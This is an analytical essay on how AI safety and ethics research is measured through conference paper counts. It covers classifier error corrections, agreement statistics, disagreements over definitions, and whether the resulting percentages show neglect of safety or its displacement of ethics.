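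*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate such margins and how to divide a limited number of hand labels between the two classes. For the right-hand column, its rule is to hand-label nearly seven non-safety papers for every safety paper. With about 1,000 hand labels split that way, the margin shrinks to one percentage point. Most of the labels go toward estimating the false positive rate because there are so many more non-safety papers for the method to label wrongly.

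Dobi and colleagues also treat false positives as the main danger for rare categories. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For the conference tracker's 2026 share of 8.3%, that threshold would be about 0.8%.

Lee and colleagues prefer the share formula to several alternatives because it still works when the proportion of positives differs between the test set and the corpus. But recall and the false positive rate must be the same in both, which may not hold if the papers in the test set are harder or easier to classify than those in the corpus, as happened with ETO's validation set.

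*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates this correction. It estimates how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points, using GPT-5.4 to judge 65,704 pairs. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model had a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 3%. The study uses these rates to correct its shares and includes their uncertainty in the final margins of error. It acknowledges that this assumes the model makes errors at the same rate throughout.

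### A false positive rate that cannot be right

Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on 225 papers: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 unrelated ones from NeurIPS.

| | Safety keywords | Ethics keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90.7% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 41.3% | 56% |

They added a language model as a second filter because of these false positive rates. But the 41% cannot apply to the papers they searched. At that rate, the safety list alone would have passed more than 6,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers, but the two lists together passed only 1,970, or 12.8%. Putting 12.8% into the correction gives a safety share of about −58%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the formula gives a meaningless negative answer whenever the observed share is below the false positive rate. The negative result here is a sign that the test and the corpus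 do not match.

Even if all 1,970 papers were false matches, the false positive rate at NeurIPS would be at most about 13%. The language model rejected 932 of them, and if it was right about every paper, the rate was between 6% and 7%.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since 75 random NeurIPS papers should have produced about ten matches, not 31. The 41% may include ethics papers. It equals 31 out of 75, but it also equals 62 out of 150, and there would be 150 negatives if Roytburg and Miller counted every paper outside safety as one. An ethics paper that mentions explainability would then be a false positive for the safety list. Because such papers are rare at NeurIPS, the rate there would be much lower. Roytburg and Miller may also have matched words more loosely in the test than in the real search, or searched more of each paper's text. These explanations are conjecture, but running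 the final filter on the same 225 papers would easily settle the question.

Roytburg and Miller measured recall on safety and ethics papers from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so these papers were especially likely to contain the keywords. Recall is probably lower for papers that use other vocabulary. If overall recall were 60% instead of 90%, the corrected count would be 50% higher.

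To check the second filter, two annotators reviewed 120 of its decisions, 40 each from ACL 2025, NeurIPS 2024 and ICML 2022. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. The filter also classified all but one of the hand-selected papers correctly. These are good results, although an average disagreement of 7.5% would affect nearly 900 of the 11,831 papers the model read. The total could still be about right if wrong inclusions and wrong exclusions roughly cancelled out. But all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check doesn't measure how many relevant papers the keywords missed.

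Roytburg and Miller report a "Cohen's kappa of .925 (111 examples)" between the two annotators. However, 111 out of 120 is exactly 92.5%, so this seems to be the plain percentage of agreement. If each annotator accepted about 60% of the papers, kappa would be about 0.85, which is still high.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures how much better two labellers agree than they would by chance:

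kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often the labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Kappa is 0 if they agree only as often as expected and 1 if they always agree.

Silva had a second model, Gemma 4, repeat both stages of the labelling on samples of papers. In the first stage, which decided whether to keep a paper, the two models agreed 98% of the time after weighting. The main model, DeepSeek, kept 12.1% of the corpus, and Gemma would have kept 12.5%. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have kept 1.5% of papers and both would have dropped about 77%, so they would have agreed 78% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, was 0.89.

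The second stage confirms that safety or ethics is one of a paper's main goals. Agreement at this stage was 85%, but kappa was only 0.46. Silva points out that 77% of papers pass this stage, so the models would often agree by chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case of the same effect. Three people classified 57 medical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities, and nearly all the trials randomised individuals. The raters agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04.

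But the imbalance explains only part of Silva's low kappa. Kappa was also low because Gemma consistently passed more papers than DeepSeek. If both models had passed 77% of the papers, expected agreement would have been 65% and kappa 0.58. A kappa of 0.46 requires an expected agreement of about 72%, so Gemma must have passed about 91%. Nearly all the disagreements must then be papers that DeepSeek dropped and Gemma would have kept. With Gemma's decisions, Silva would have confirmed about 7,600 safety and ethics papers instead of 6,408.

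Zec and colleagues recommend replacing kappa with Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that never puts the agreement expected by chance above 50%. Silva reports an AC1 of 0.79 for the second stage. AC1 is more stable when one label dominates, but it can be high even when labellers agree on the rare label only by chance. Suppose two labellers each mark a random 5% of papers as safety. They would agree on 90.5% of papers, almost always because neither marked the paper. Kappa would be 0, but AC1 would be about 0.9. For a topic as rare as safety, a better measure is the share of papers marked by at least one labeller that both marked.

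### A second model and one human judge

Comparing two models shows whether a count depends on the choice of model, and can show which labels are unstable and deserve more attention. The choice of model hardly affects Silva's first stage but affects the second to some extent.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that the labels are right, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors, and that even models with no known connection can share almost all their errors. Using a more accurate second model may therefore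 not make the check more independent.

When two models can only keep or drop a paper, they agree whenever both are wrong. Silva also gave both models the same prompts, so any misleading instruction could have misled both.

To find out which model was right when they disagreed, one of Silva's authors judged all 131 disputed labels, on 124 papers. The author sided with the main model on 96 of them, or 73%. The results for the two stages were quite different:

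| Disputed decision | Sided with DeepSeek | Sided with Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paper in the first stage | 12 | 18 |
| Confirm it in the second stage | 29 | 5 |

The 29 to 5 result supports Silva's stricter standard in the second stage. In the first stage, all 18 of DeepSeek's errors were papers it should have dropped. DeepSeek had kept 200 of the papers in the sample, so it was wrong to keep at least 9% of them. The true share could be higher because nobody read the papers on which the models agreed. The second stage probably removed many of the wrongly kept papers.

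Medical researchers have long known the problem with checking only disagreements, a practice they call discrepancy analysis or discrepant resolution. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that experts generally advise against it because it gives biased estimates of a test's accuracy. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* lists it among inappropriate practices. The bias arises because a human checks only the cases where the two results differ, so any error that both results share still counts as a success.

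Silva avoids that mistake and warns that the 73% is not an estimate of accuracy over the corpus. But Silva's count has no measured precision or recall, so nobody can apply either correction to it. The judge never saw a safety paper that both models had dropped. There was also only one judge, so we can't tell how often another reader would have decided differently. Silva's appendix does not make clear whether the judge could see the models' labels.

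Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to also check some of the cases where the tests agree. For Silva's first stage, that would mean reading up to 370 more abstracts, which two people could do in a few days. Even if they found no missed papers among the 200 that DeepSeek had rejected, the corpus could still contain as many as 900 missed papers, which is a lot compared with the 2,182 confirmed safety papers. Lowering that upper limit would require a larger sample of rejected papers.

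### A checklist for published counts

A count deserves more trust if the researchers:

- drew their test papers at random from the corpus they counted, or weighted the results back to it
- read papers that the method had rejected, since recall is otherwise unknown
- labelled the papers without seeing the machine's answers, with at least two readers, and did not reuse papers that had helped to write the keywords or prompt
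- reported precision, recall and the false positive rate for safety itself, with the number of papers behind each figure
- checked early and late years separately before claiming a trend
- made sure that the error rates were possible given the number of papers labelled

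## How much the answer changes with the definition and the method

Two counts can both meet every item on that checklist and still give very different answers because the teams defined safety differently. The best evidence of how much the definition matters comes from papers that two teams labelled separately.

### The same papers, labelled twice

Silva looked up Roytburg and Miller's papers by title, conference and year, and found matches for 4,317 of the 5,446 papers from conferences in both studies. Many of the unmatched papers are probably from workshops or datasets tracks, which Silva excludes. The table shows how Silva's first stage of labelling classified the matched papers.

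| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 10% | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18% | 19% | 45% | 18% |
| All | 4,317 | 45% | 16% | 19% | 20% |

Roytburg and Miller count explainability as part of safety. By their labels, these papers divide almost evenly, with 2,226 on safety and 2,091 on ethics. By Silva's labels, about 1,940 are on ethics and 680 on safety, a ratio of nearly three to one.

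The two teams disagree mainly about which technical papers are about safety, and they mostly agree about what ethics research is. Only about 8% of the papers moved between safety and ethics, while 39% moved out of both into reliability or general machine learning.

Silva's separate class for reliability is part of the reason, but adding it back to safety would recover only 59% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller count as safety. Silva classes another 30% as general machine learning. Silva explains that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning, which discourages a system from relying on actions that its training data doesn't cover.

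The two studies probably also classify research on unfamiliar data differently. Roytburg and Miller search for "out-of-distribution" and "distributional shift", and their prompt counts robustness as part of safety. Silva's general class includes work on generalisation. A paper on making a classifier work on scans from a new hospital could therefore count as safety in one study and general machine learning in the other, without either study's model making a mistake.

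Silva says the comparison confirms that the scope of safety is a matter of definition. That goes a little too far, because the studies also used different models and procedures. For example, Roytburg and Miller's model judged papers in batches of eight from the same conference, and a paper might look more relevant beside seven weak candidates than alone. To separate the effects, someone would have to test both definitions with the same model.

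Agreement also ranged from 97% at FAccT to 37% at NeurIPS. These figures seem to be the percentage of Roytburg and Miller's papers that Silva also classified as safety or ethics. High agreement is easy to reach at FAccT, since a method that labelled every paper "ethics" would do about as well. At NeurIPS most papers belong to neither field, so the labels depend on difficult decisions about whether to count work on robustness, uncertainty and generalisation.

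The mix of safety and ethics papers cannot fully explain the low figure at NeurIPS. Across all conferences, Silva counted 86% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers and 37% of their safety papers as either safety or ethics. At those rates, agreement at NeurIPS would be 37% only if Roytburg and Miller had found almost no ethics papers there. NeurIPS publishes plenty of work on privacy and fairness, so the teams must also have disagreed more than usual about papers of the same kind.

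The comparison starts from papers that Roytburg and Miller had accepted, so it can't directly show how many they missed. By Silva's first-stage labels, about 2,600 of the matched papers are safety or ethics, or about 3,300 after scaling up for the titles that didn't match. But Silva's stricter second stage confirmed 3,913 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2024 alone. Even after subtracting every paper from EAAMO, which Roytburg and Miller did not search, the gap suggests that their filters missed at least 500 papers that Silva would include.

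### The 2025 figures side by side

The table compares estimates for 2025, the latest year that all three sources cover. The shares for the AI Index's six conferences use Silva's totals of main-track papers.

| Count | Conferences | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, responsible AI | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI | – | 7.6–8.0% at each |
| AI Index, responsible AI | The same four, FAccT and AIES | 1,521 | 9.5% |
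| AI Index, security and safety | The same six | 641 | 4.0% |
| Conference tracker, safety | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 744 | 6.1% |
| Silva, safety | Ten machine learning, language and ethics conferences | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| Silva, ethics | The same ten | 1,213 | 6.0% |
| Silva, ethics | The same ten without the ethics conferences | 836 | 4.2% |

The choice of conferences explains the gap between the 8% and 9.5% estimates for responsible AI, and between the 4.2% and 6.0% estimates for ethics. Silva's estimate of the safety share is 6.4% with or without the ethics conferences, because those conferences publish so few papers of any kind.

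The AI Index's 8% is larger than the tracker's 6.1% because responsible AI also includes fairness, privacy and explainability. The gap is surprisingly small given how much more responsible AI covers. Silva classifies 10.6% of papers at the machine learning and language conferences as safety or ethics, despite excluding most explainability research. The language conferences probably raise that figure, since their combined share was higher over the six years.

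It is fairer to compare counts from the same six conferences. From 2020 to 2025, Stanford HAI counted 5,620 responsible AI papers at them, or 10.3% of the total. Silva's figures imply between 4,700 and 4,800 safety and ethics papers, or nearly 9%. The AI Index's broader definition produces a count only about a fifth larger. Its keywords must miss enough papers to offset many of those that only its definition covers.

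### How a broad keyword topic can find fewer safety papers

The AI Index's topic of security and safety contains 641 papers, fewer than the 744 in the tracker's safety class. The AI Index's topic should be the larger of the two, because it covers cybersecurity and attacks on image classifiers as well as language models, and it draws on three more conferences.

Much of the difference comes from Stanford HAI's keyword list, which puts interpretability under transparency and has no keywords for alignment or oversight. In the tracker, interpretability, alignment training and scalable oversight make up 55% of safety papers. If the mix was similar in 2025, about 400 of that year's 744 papers were on those three topics. The AI Index would have put them under security and safety only if they also contained a word such as "safety" or "attacks".

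That leaves about 340 papers on the tracker's other topics. Even if the AI Index found all of them, the other 300 or so of its 641 papers would have to be either alignment or interpretability papers that happened to contain a listed word, or papers that the tracker doesn't cover or doesn't count as safety. The two sets could overlap by only about half.

Two counts can have similar totals but include different papers. Adding the AI Index's transparency papers to its security and safety papers would give at most 1,046, or 6.6% of the papers at the six conferences. That is close to the tracker's 6.1%, but the added papers would include work on causality and on explaining medical classifiers.

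### A flat trend and a steep one

The AI Index and the tracker disagree even more about growth:

| Year | AI Index, responsible AI | AI Index, security and safety | Tracker, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9.0% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 10.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 10.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 10.9% | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 9.5% | 4.0% | 6.1% |

The responsible AI share rose until 2023 and then fell back close to its starting level, while the tracker's share rose about ninefold over the same years.

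Some of the confusion comes from reporting the number of papers instead of their share of the total. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) reported that responsible AI papers increased by 28.8% between 2023 and 2024, under the heading "RAI gains attention from academic researchers". By Silva's totals, the number of papers at the six conferences grew by 37% over the same period, so responsible AI's share fell.

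In 2020 the AI Index's security and safety topic contained 168 papers, while the tracker found only 26 safety papers at its three conferences. Most of the difference probably came from research on attacks against image classifiers and on the security of other narrow systems, which the AI Index included and the tracker did not. The tracker's definition began to include these researchers' work only as they moved to language models.

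The definition of a topic can determine whether research on it appears to grow. Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers in 2020 and 1,000 in 2025, and 30 each year are about attacks on models. In 2020, 28 of the 30 concern image classifiers and two concern language models. In 2025, 25 concern language models. If the topic is defined by the word "attacks", its share stays at 3%. If it is limited to attacks on language models, its share rises from 0.2% to 2.5%, more than twelvefold, although the amount of research on attacks has not changed.

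The AI Index's fixed keyword list could also miss some real growth. If the true share of responsible AI papers had doubled between 2020 and 2025, recall would have had to fall by almost half to produce the observed change from 9.0% to 9.5%, ignoring false positives. Such a fall seems unlikely for privacy and fairness, where standard terms such as "differential privacy" and "group fairness" remain in use. It is more plausible for alignment, where much of the vocabulary is new and the list contains almost none of it.

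### Whether safety started near zero by definition

The tracker's and Silva's definitions refer to highly capable AI systems. Few models in 2019 were capable enough for anyone to worry about misuse or loss of control, so a count based on these definitions would have started near zero even if researchers had cared as much about safety as they do now.

If this explains much of the growth, topics that need a capable model should have grown fastest. Silva's breakdown fits that prediction:

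| Kind of safety research | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 | Change in share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking, defending, constraining and testing models | 6 | About 770 | More than 40-fold rise |
| Understanding models | 19 | About 417 | Nearly eightfold rise |
| Agent foundations | 6 | About 8 | Fell by half |

Research on agent foundations does not require a working model, so it could have grown at any time, but its share fell. Research on attacking and constraining models grew most. Under Silva's rules, such work counts as safety mainly when it concerns language models or agents.

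The explanation fits work on understanding models less well. Silva accepts interpretability research on toy models, so researchers could have produced plenty of qualifying papers in 2020, but the share still rose nearly eightfold. This looks more like real growth, although Silva puts explanations of narrow models under reliability, and much of the earlier research on explaining neural networks was of that kind.

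ETO's estimate also suggests that the definition is not the whole explanation. ETO counts the robustness of both image classifiers and chatbots as safety, and safety's share of its articles still nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. But that is much less than the tracker's 25-fold rise, and ETO's period ends before the steepest part of that rise.

The tracker's data could test this better, because its makers classified every accepted paper and published the results. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of safety papers rose by 5.4 percentage points. If the share of papers on reliability and explainability fell by about the same amount, researchers were probably asking existing questions about newer models. If that share held steady, most of the safety papers are additional work.

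Measuring safety as a share of language-model papers, rather than of all papers, would answer a related question. Suppose that language models were the subject of 4% of conference papers in 2020 and 40% in 2025, and that all safety papers were about language models. Using the tracker's shares, safety would have fallen from 18% to 15% of language-model research. The 4% and 40% are invented, but the example shows that safety can grow rapidly as a share of all papers without growing as a share of language-model research.

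### Authors who adopt the vocabulary of safety

An author can also make a paper look like safety research without changing the experiment. A method for detecting unusual inputs might have been described as "improving reliability" in a 2019 abstract and as "ensuring the safe deployment of AI" now. According to the 2024 blog post *You should go to ML conferences*, safety concerns were part of the motivation for hundreds of papers, and about a third of the best-paper awards at ICML were relevant to safety or alignment. These are a visitor's impressions, but they show how much a count could grow if it included every paper that mentions safety.

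Silva's second stage, which drops papers where safety or ethics is only a side note, removed 31% of the papers first labelled safety, compared with 19% of those labelled ethics. Safety may therefore be a secondary motive more often than ethics is, although the first stage may instead have been less accurate at labelling safety papers.

The second stage seems to have removed a shrinking proportion of the safety candidates. Silva reports that the confirmed share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the first-stage share in every year. A gap of 1.5 points would mean that only about a quarter of the candidates passed in 2020, but about four-fifths passed in 2025. If authors were increasingly adding a sentence about safety to unrelated papers, the proportion removed should have grown.

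This is good evidence against the crudest kind of relabelling. It is weaker evidence that authors aren't rewriting whole abstracts around safety, because the model was used to classify their purpose from the title and abstract. Most of the recent growth in the tracker came from people without a detectable link to the safety community. Authors adopting fashionable language could explain this, but so could new researchers entering the field.

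Someone could test for relabelling by deleting the sentences about motivation from a sample of abstracts and running the classifier again. If the deletion reduced safety's share much more in 2025 than in 2020, wording would explain some of the growth. Readers could also compare only the methods and experiments in papers that the same researchers wrote before and after safety became popular. This would make it easy to recognise a robustness researcher who now runs the same tests under a new name.

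### Two counts that agree for the same reasons

Silva and the tracker report almost the same safety shares: 0.5% and 0.7% in 2020, 1.5% for both in 2023, 4.0% and 4.2% in 2024, and 6.4% and 6.1% in 2025. This agreement only weakly confirms the figures, because the two counts use nearly identical classes and models from the same family.

The counts also agree less closely when compared at the same step. The tracker labels each paper as safety or not in one pass, which gives 3.2% of papers for 2020 to 2025. Silva's first pass gives 4.6%, partly because Silva instructs the model to keep doubtful papers and partly because the pass covers other conferences. Silva's figure falls to 3.1% only after the second stage, so the final figures are close because differences in the instructions, the conferences and the number of stages happen to cancel out.

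The agreement shows that the result is stable under some changes, such as adding AAAI and the language conferences. Testing a model from another company and, separately, a definition written by someone else would be more informative.

### How to run a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis repeats a calculation with different reasonable choices to find out which of them affect the result. For a count of safety papers, it could work as follows:

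1. Choose a baseline and write down every decision behind it, including the definition, conferences, treatment of workshops, labelling model, prompt and threshold.
2. For each decision, choose one or two alternatives that a sensible critic might prefer. Do this before seeing their results.
3. Change one decision, leave the others alone, and recalculate the share for every year.
4. Test combinations of the decisions that mattered most, since their effects may not simply add up.
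5. Publish the full range, and say for each conclusion which changes would reverse it.

The team can label a random sample instead of relabeling the whole corpus each time, as long as every version labels the same papers. Suppose two prompts give 6% and 8% as the share of safety papers, each on a separate sample of 2,000 papers. The difference of two percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. If both prompts label the same 2,000 papers, and the second adds 50 safety papers and removes ten, the margin is about 0.8 points.

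Silva's published figures are enough for a partial analysis. The table shows the combined share of safety and ethics papers for 2020 to 2025:

| Change from the baseline | Safety and ethics share |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| Stop after the first stage | 12.1% |
| Use Gemma's decisions in the second stage | About 11% |
| Leave out the three ethics conferences | 7.3% |
| Use only machine learning conferences | 6.2% |
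| Use only language conferences | 10.9% |

The result ranges from 6.2% to 12.1% even when the definitions stay the same. It would also change if safety included reliability, but Silva hasn't yet published the reliability total needed to calculate by how much. The matched papers suggest a large change, since more of them fell under reliability than under safety.

The definition and the choice of conferences need testing together, because the effect of changing one depends on the other. Counting work on the robustness of image classifiers as safety research would probably add many papers at NeurIPS but hardly any at a language conference. Testing the change at only one of them would give a poor estimate of its effect on the whole corpus.

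To separate the effect of the definition from that of the model, a team could have DeepSeek and Gemini each label the same 2,000 papers twice, once with Silva's definition and once with Roytburg and Miller's. If changing the definition moves the safety share by five percentage points and changing the model moves it by one, the debate should focus on definitions. The sample should include papers that both original studies rejected, because a sample of only matched papers would leave out any that both methods missed.

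A team should report growth in percentage points as well as multiples. Silva's confirmed safety share rose 13-fold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. If the first-stage share was always 1.5 points higher, it rose only fourfold, from 2.0% to 7.9%. Either way, the increase is 5.9 points. The looser first-stage labels may contain more mistakes, but adding even a few real safety papers to such a small starting figure can change the multiple a lot.

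The finding that ethics has a fairly stable share of conference papers holds up well when the definition and method change. In Silva's count, the share stayed between 5% and 7%. In the AI Index, which used a different definition and a keyword search, fairness and privacy together accounted for at most 4.1% in 2020 and at most 4.5% in 2025. The two sets of labels for the matched papers also agreed much better on ethics than on safety.

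The rise in safety research on language models since 2023 still appears when the choice of conferences or the strictness of the labels changes. The AI Index's security and safety topic, however, rose by less than a percentage point over the same period and was lower in 2025 than in 2022. A careful claim about the rise would therefore specify language models or highly capable systems rather than AI safety in general.

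The claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025 depends on Silva's definition. If safety includes robustness and explainability, as it does for Roytburg and Miller, the two fields were about the same size over the whole period. Even with Silva's definition, the claim is secure only at the machine learning and language conferences, where safety leads by 419 papers.

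## What a paper count can support

People cite paper counts more often to argue that the field has its priorities wrong than to support a narrow claim, such as that safety research on language models has grown.

### Whether 2% means neglect

ETO called safety research "a drop in the bucket" when it published its first estimate, and the figure spread quickly. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) said Georgetown had found safety to be "underrepresented", but ETO had measured safety's share of AI research without setting a standard for what that share should be.

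Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made more prominent use of a paper count in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The final version, published in *Science* in May 2024, estimates that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and offers this as evidence that humanity puts far more into making AI powerful than into making it safe. The estimate rests on two sources from the same Georgetown centre, Toner and Acharya's brief and ETO's Almanac. The University of Oxford cited the percentage in a 2024 press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, which called safety research "seriously lacking".

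ETO defines safety broadly, so the share of research on the extreme risks that worry Bengio and his co-authors must be less than 2%. If those risks are as serious as they believe, it is reasonable to call even 2% very low.

Semafor reported the same figure but noted that supporters of effective accelerationism, who think that worrying about AI's risks holds back progress, could draw the opposite conclusion, that 30,000 safety papers is a lot for such a young technology. It asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T went on sale. The comparison doesn't settle much, since most of the 30,000 papers probably concern the faults of ordinary AI systems and not the risks in dispute. Nobody can call a total or a percentage too high or too low without a view of how much research the problem needs.

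People who have such a view disagree widely:

- Bengio and his co-authors want large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.
- In the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine learning researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, but this is a preferred direction and not a target.
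- The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) wants safety research to keep pace with AI capabilities.
- *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that extra effort now does more good in advocacy than in research.
- Tamlyn Hunt, whom Semafor quotes, thinks research cannot make superintelligence safe and that only a pause would work.

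The 2% would be far too low by the first standard and irrelevant by the last. The first standard is hard to apply because it concerns the budgets of companies and public funders, while ETO counted papers from everywhere. The 17% that Strauss and colleagues found among five companies' papers on generative AI is a closer match. It is about half of the proposed third, but it is still a share of papers rather than money.

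Singapore's standard seems the easiest to test with a count, since ETO's figures show safety papers growing faster than AI papers. But the number of AI papers is a poor measure of capabilities. The Singapore report describes the pace of AI partly through revenue from frontier models, which grew by more than 400% in a year.

Effective altruists also use "neglected" in a more specific sense, for problems that receive so few resources that additional work achieves more. They have usually based this judgement on the number of people working on a problem and the money spent on it. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post, quotes a 2017 estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on making AI safe. The post argues in reply that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least as much as effective altruists do,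 to within an order of magnitude. A commenter objected that nobody would call animal welfare well covered just because many academics study animals.

A count near zero is better evidence of a gap. *Brainrot* (2026) looked for papers on deskilling, the loss of skills through reliance on AI, at the main machine learning and language conferences. It found none, and only two on addiction, although it classed about 12% of the 2025 papers there as safety papers. Almost anyone who takes these risks seriously would want more than two papers. But psychologists and education researchers seem most likely to study them, and they mostly publish elsewhere, so the result shows a gap at those conferences, not necessarily in research as a whole.

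### Whether safety has displaced ethics

Silva writes that safety is "overshadowing AI ethics". The best evidence that safety is displacing ethics comes from the seven machine learning and language conferences, where safety trailed ethics for years but had one and a half times as many papers in 2025. Silva also says the ethics share at these conferences fell to 4.2%.

The table compares 2025 with the five previous years together, using Silva's totals:

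| | 2020–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics share, all ten conferences | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| Ethics share, seven machine learning and language conferences | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Safety share, all ten conferences | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Safety share, seven machine learning and language conferences | 1.8% | 6.4% |

The 4.2% ethics share at these conferences is slightly above the average for the previous five years, though it may be lower than in some recent year. The share was therefore about as low before safety research took off.

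As safety's share of papers grew, the share of general machine learning and reliability research fell, while ethics grew slightly. Safety and ethics together rose from 5.1% of papers in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025, and ethics accounted for 1.4 points of that increase. The mix of ethics topics hardly changed. Fairness remained at about 40% of ethics papers and privacy at about 22%, so ethics research did not shift from discrimination to more mathematical work.

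These figures rule out a collapse of ethics research at the conferences, but not the possibility that ethics would have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many students and so much money. To investigate this, researchers could check what everyone who published ethics or safety papers in 2020–2022 was writing about in 2025. If many more people had moved from ethics to safety than the other way, displacement would be more plausible. Roytburg and Miller's author data could be a starting point.

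Silva and Oduro also argue that governments have shifted their attention from present harms to existential risk. That could be true even if ethics researchers published more every year.

### Whether safety research is mostly about speculative catastrophe

Outsiders have some reason to associate AI safety with catastrophic risk. Most companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* finds that words for catastrophic risk are among those that best distinguish safety papers from ethics papers. Its collection includes many papers taken directly from safety organisations' websites.

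But a word that ethics papers hardly ever use can be distinctive of safety papers without being common in them. The risk that came up most often in the same collection was poor system specification, which included poor modelling choices, overfitting and unreliable benchmarks.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The most common was poor performance on noisy or unusual data, and the least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes whether a system would accept correction and what happens if it can rewrite its own code. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that very few of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy.

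The search favoured this result. It returned only papers containing a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many ordinary statistics papers. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss catastrophic risk much more freely. Silva's narrow definition is a tougher test, but even under that definition, the topics closest to catastrophe account for only 1.3% of safety papers.

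Someone who worries about catastrophe could reply that these labels don't show the purpose of the work. A researcher who fears that future systems will deceive people might study how a small model represents facts, and the abstract would read like that of any other interpretability paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make the related point that ideas such as adversarial robustness matter for both present and distant risks.

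A count by topic can't refute this reply. The conference tracker links about one in six safety papers from 2026 to the established safety community. But concern about catastrophe surely motivates some papers from outside that community, and some people within it have other motives, so this share is not a reliable measure of how many papers the concern motivates. A survey of authors would be a better test. For now, the counts contradict the claim that safety papers are mostly about catastrophe, but not the claim that many of their authors hope to prevent one.

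### Why papers are a poor measure of effort

All three arguments rely on papers representing similar amounts of work, but papers vary enormously in cost. One may take a student two months on a single graphics card, while another takes a large team a year and a huge computing budget. Suppose 8 of 100 papers are about safety and cost $100,000 each, while the other 92 cost $500,000 each. Safety then accounts for 8% of the papers but only 1.7% of the spending. These costs are invented, but safety papers could plausibly be cheaper on average at companies whose other research includes training very large models.

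A paper count is also an imprecise measure of how many people work on safety or ethics. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 78% of authors appeared only once. Some may work on safety or ethics full-time and publish slowly, while others probably helped with one project and went back to something else. A senior researcher who supervises ten students can appear on dozens of papers without having spent more than a few days on some of them.

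Publishing habits also differ between fields. A machine learning researcher may co-author several conference papers a year, while a legal scholar or philosopher working on AI ethics might spend that year on one long article or part of a book. Paper counts therefore tend to favour whichever of safety and ethics has more computer scientists. The problem is smaller at general machine learning conferences, where both kinds of paper must meet much the same expectations.

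Some work appears only in reports, posts or internal documents, and safety's share of a company's publications can change because its other teams publish more or less. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests that safety's share of Anthropic's output may have fallen simply because its capabilities researchers had begun to publish more.

Spending, working time or computing power would measure effort better than paper counts do, but companies rarely publish them by topic. Without such data, paper counts are most useful for comparing similar papers over time, such as those at one conference. The type of work and the effort behind each paper can also change within a conference, but usually less than they differ between a company laboratory and a law school.

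### Whether citations help

One way to allow for differences between papers is to give more weight to those that other researchers cite. In its second edition, ETO found that safety articles had 28 citations on average, compared with 16 for all AI articles. If safety made up 2% of the articles, it therefore received

2% × 28 / 16 = 3.5%

of the citations. With the average of 33 from the first edition, the result is 4.1%.

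Several things besides influence affect average citation counts, so the averages alone don't show that safety research is unusually influential. For example, safety output has grown faster than AI output, so its articles are newer on average. This makes safety look less cited than it would in a comparison of articles of the same age.

The authors' countries and employers probably have the opposite effect, raising the average for safety articles. In ETO's current Almanac, safety articles with American authors average 48 citations and those with Indian authors 13, while Microsoft's average about 100. In the first edition, 40% of safety articles had American authors, compared with 18% of all AI articles. If American articles on any AI topic averaged 30 citations and all others 13, AI as a whole would average 16, but safety would average 20 just because more of its articles had American authors.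 That would account for about a quarter of the difference ETO found in that edition.

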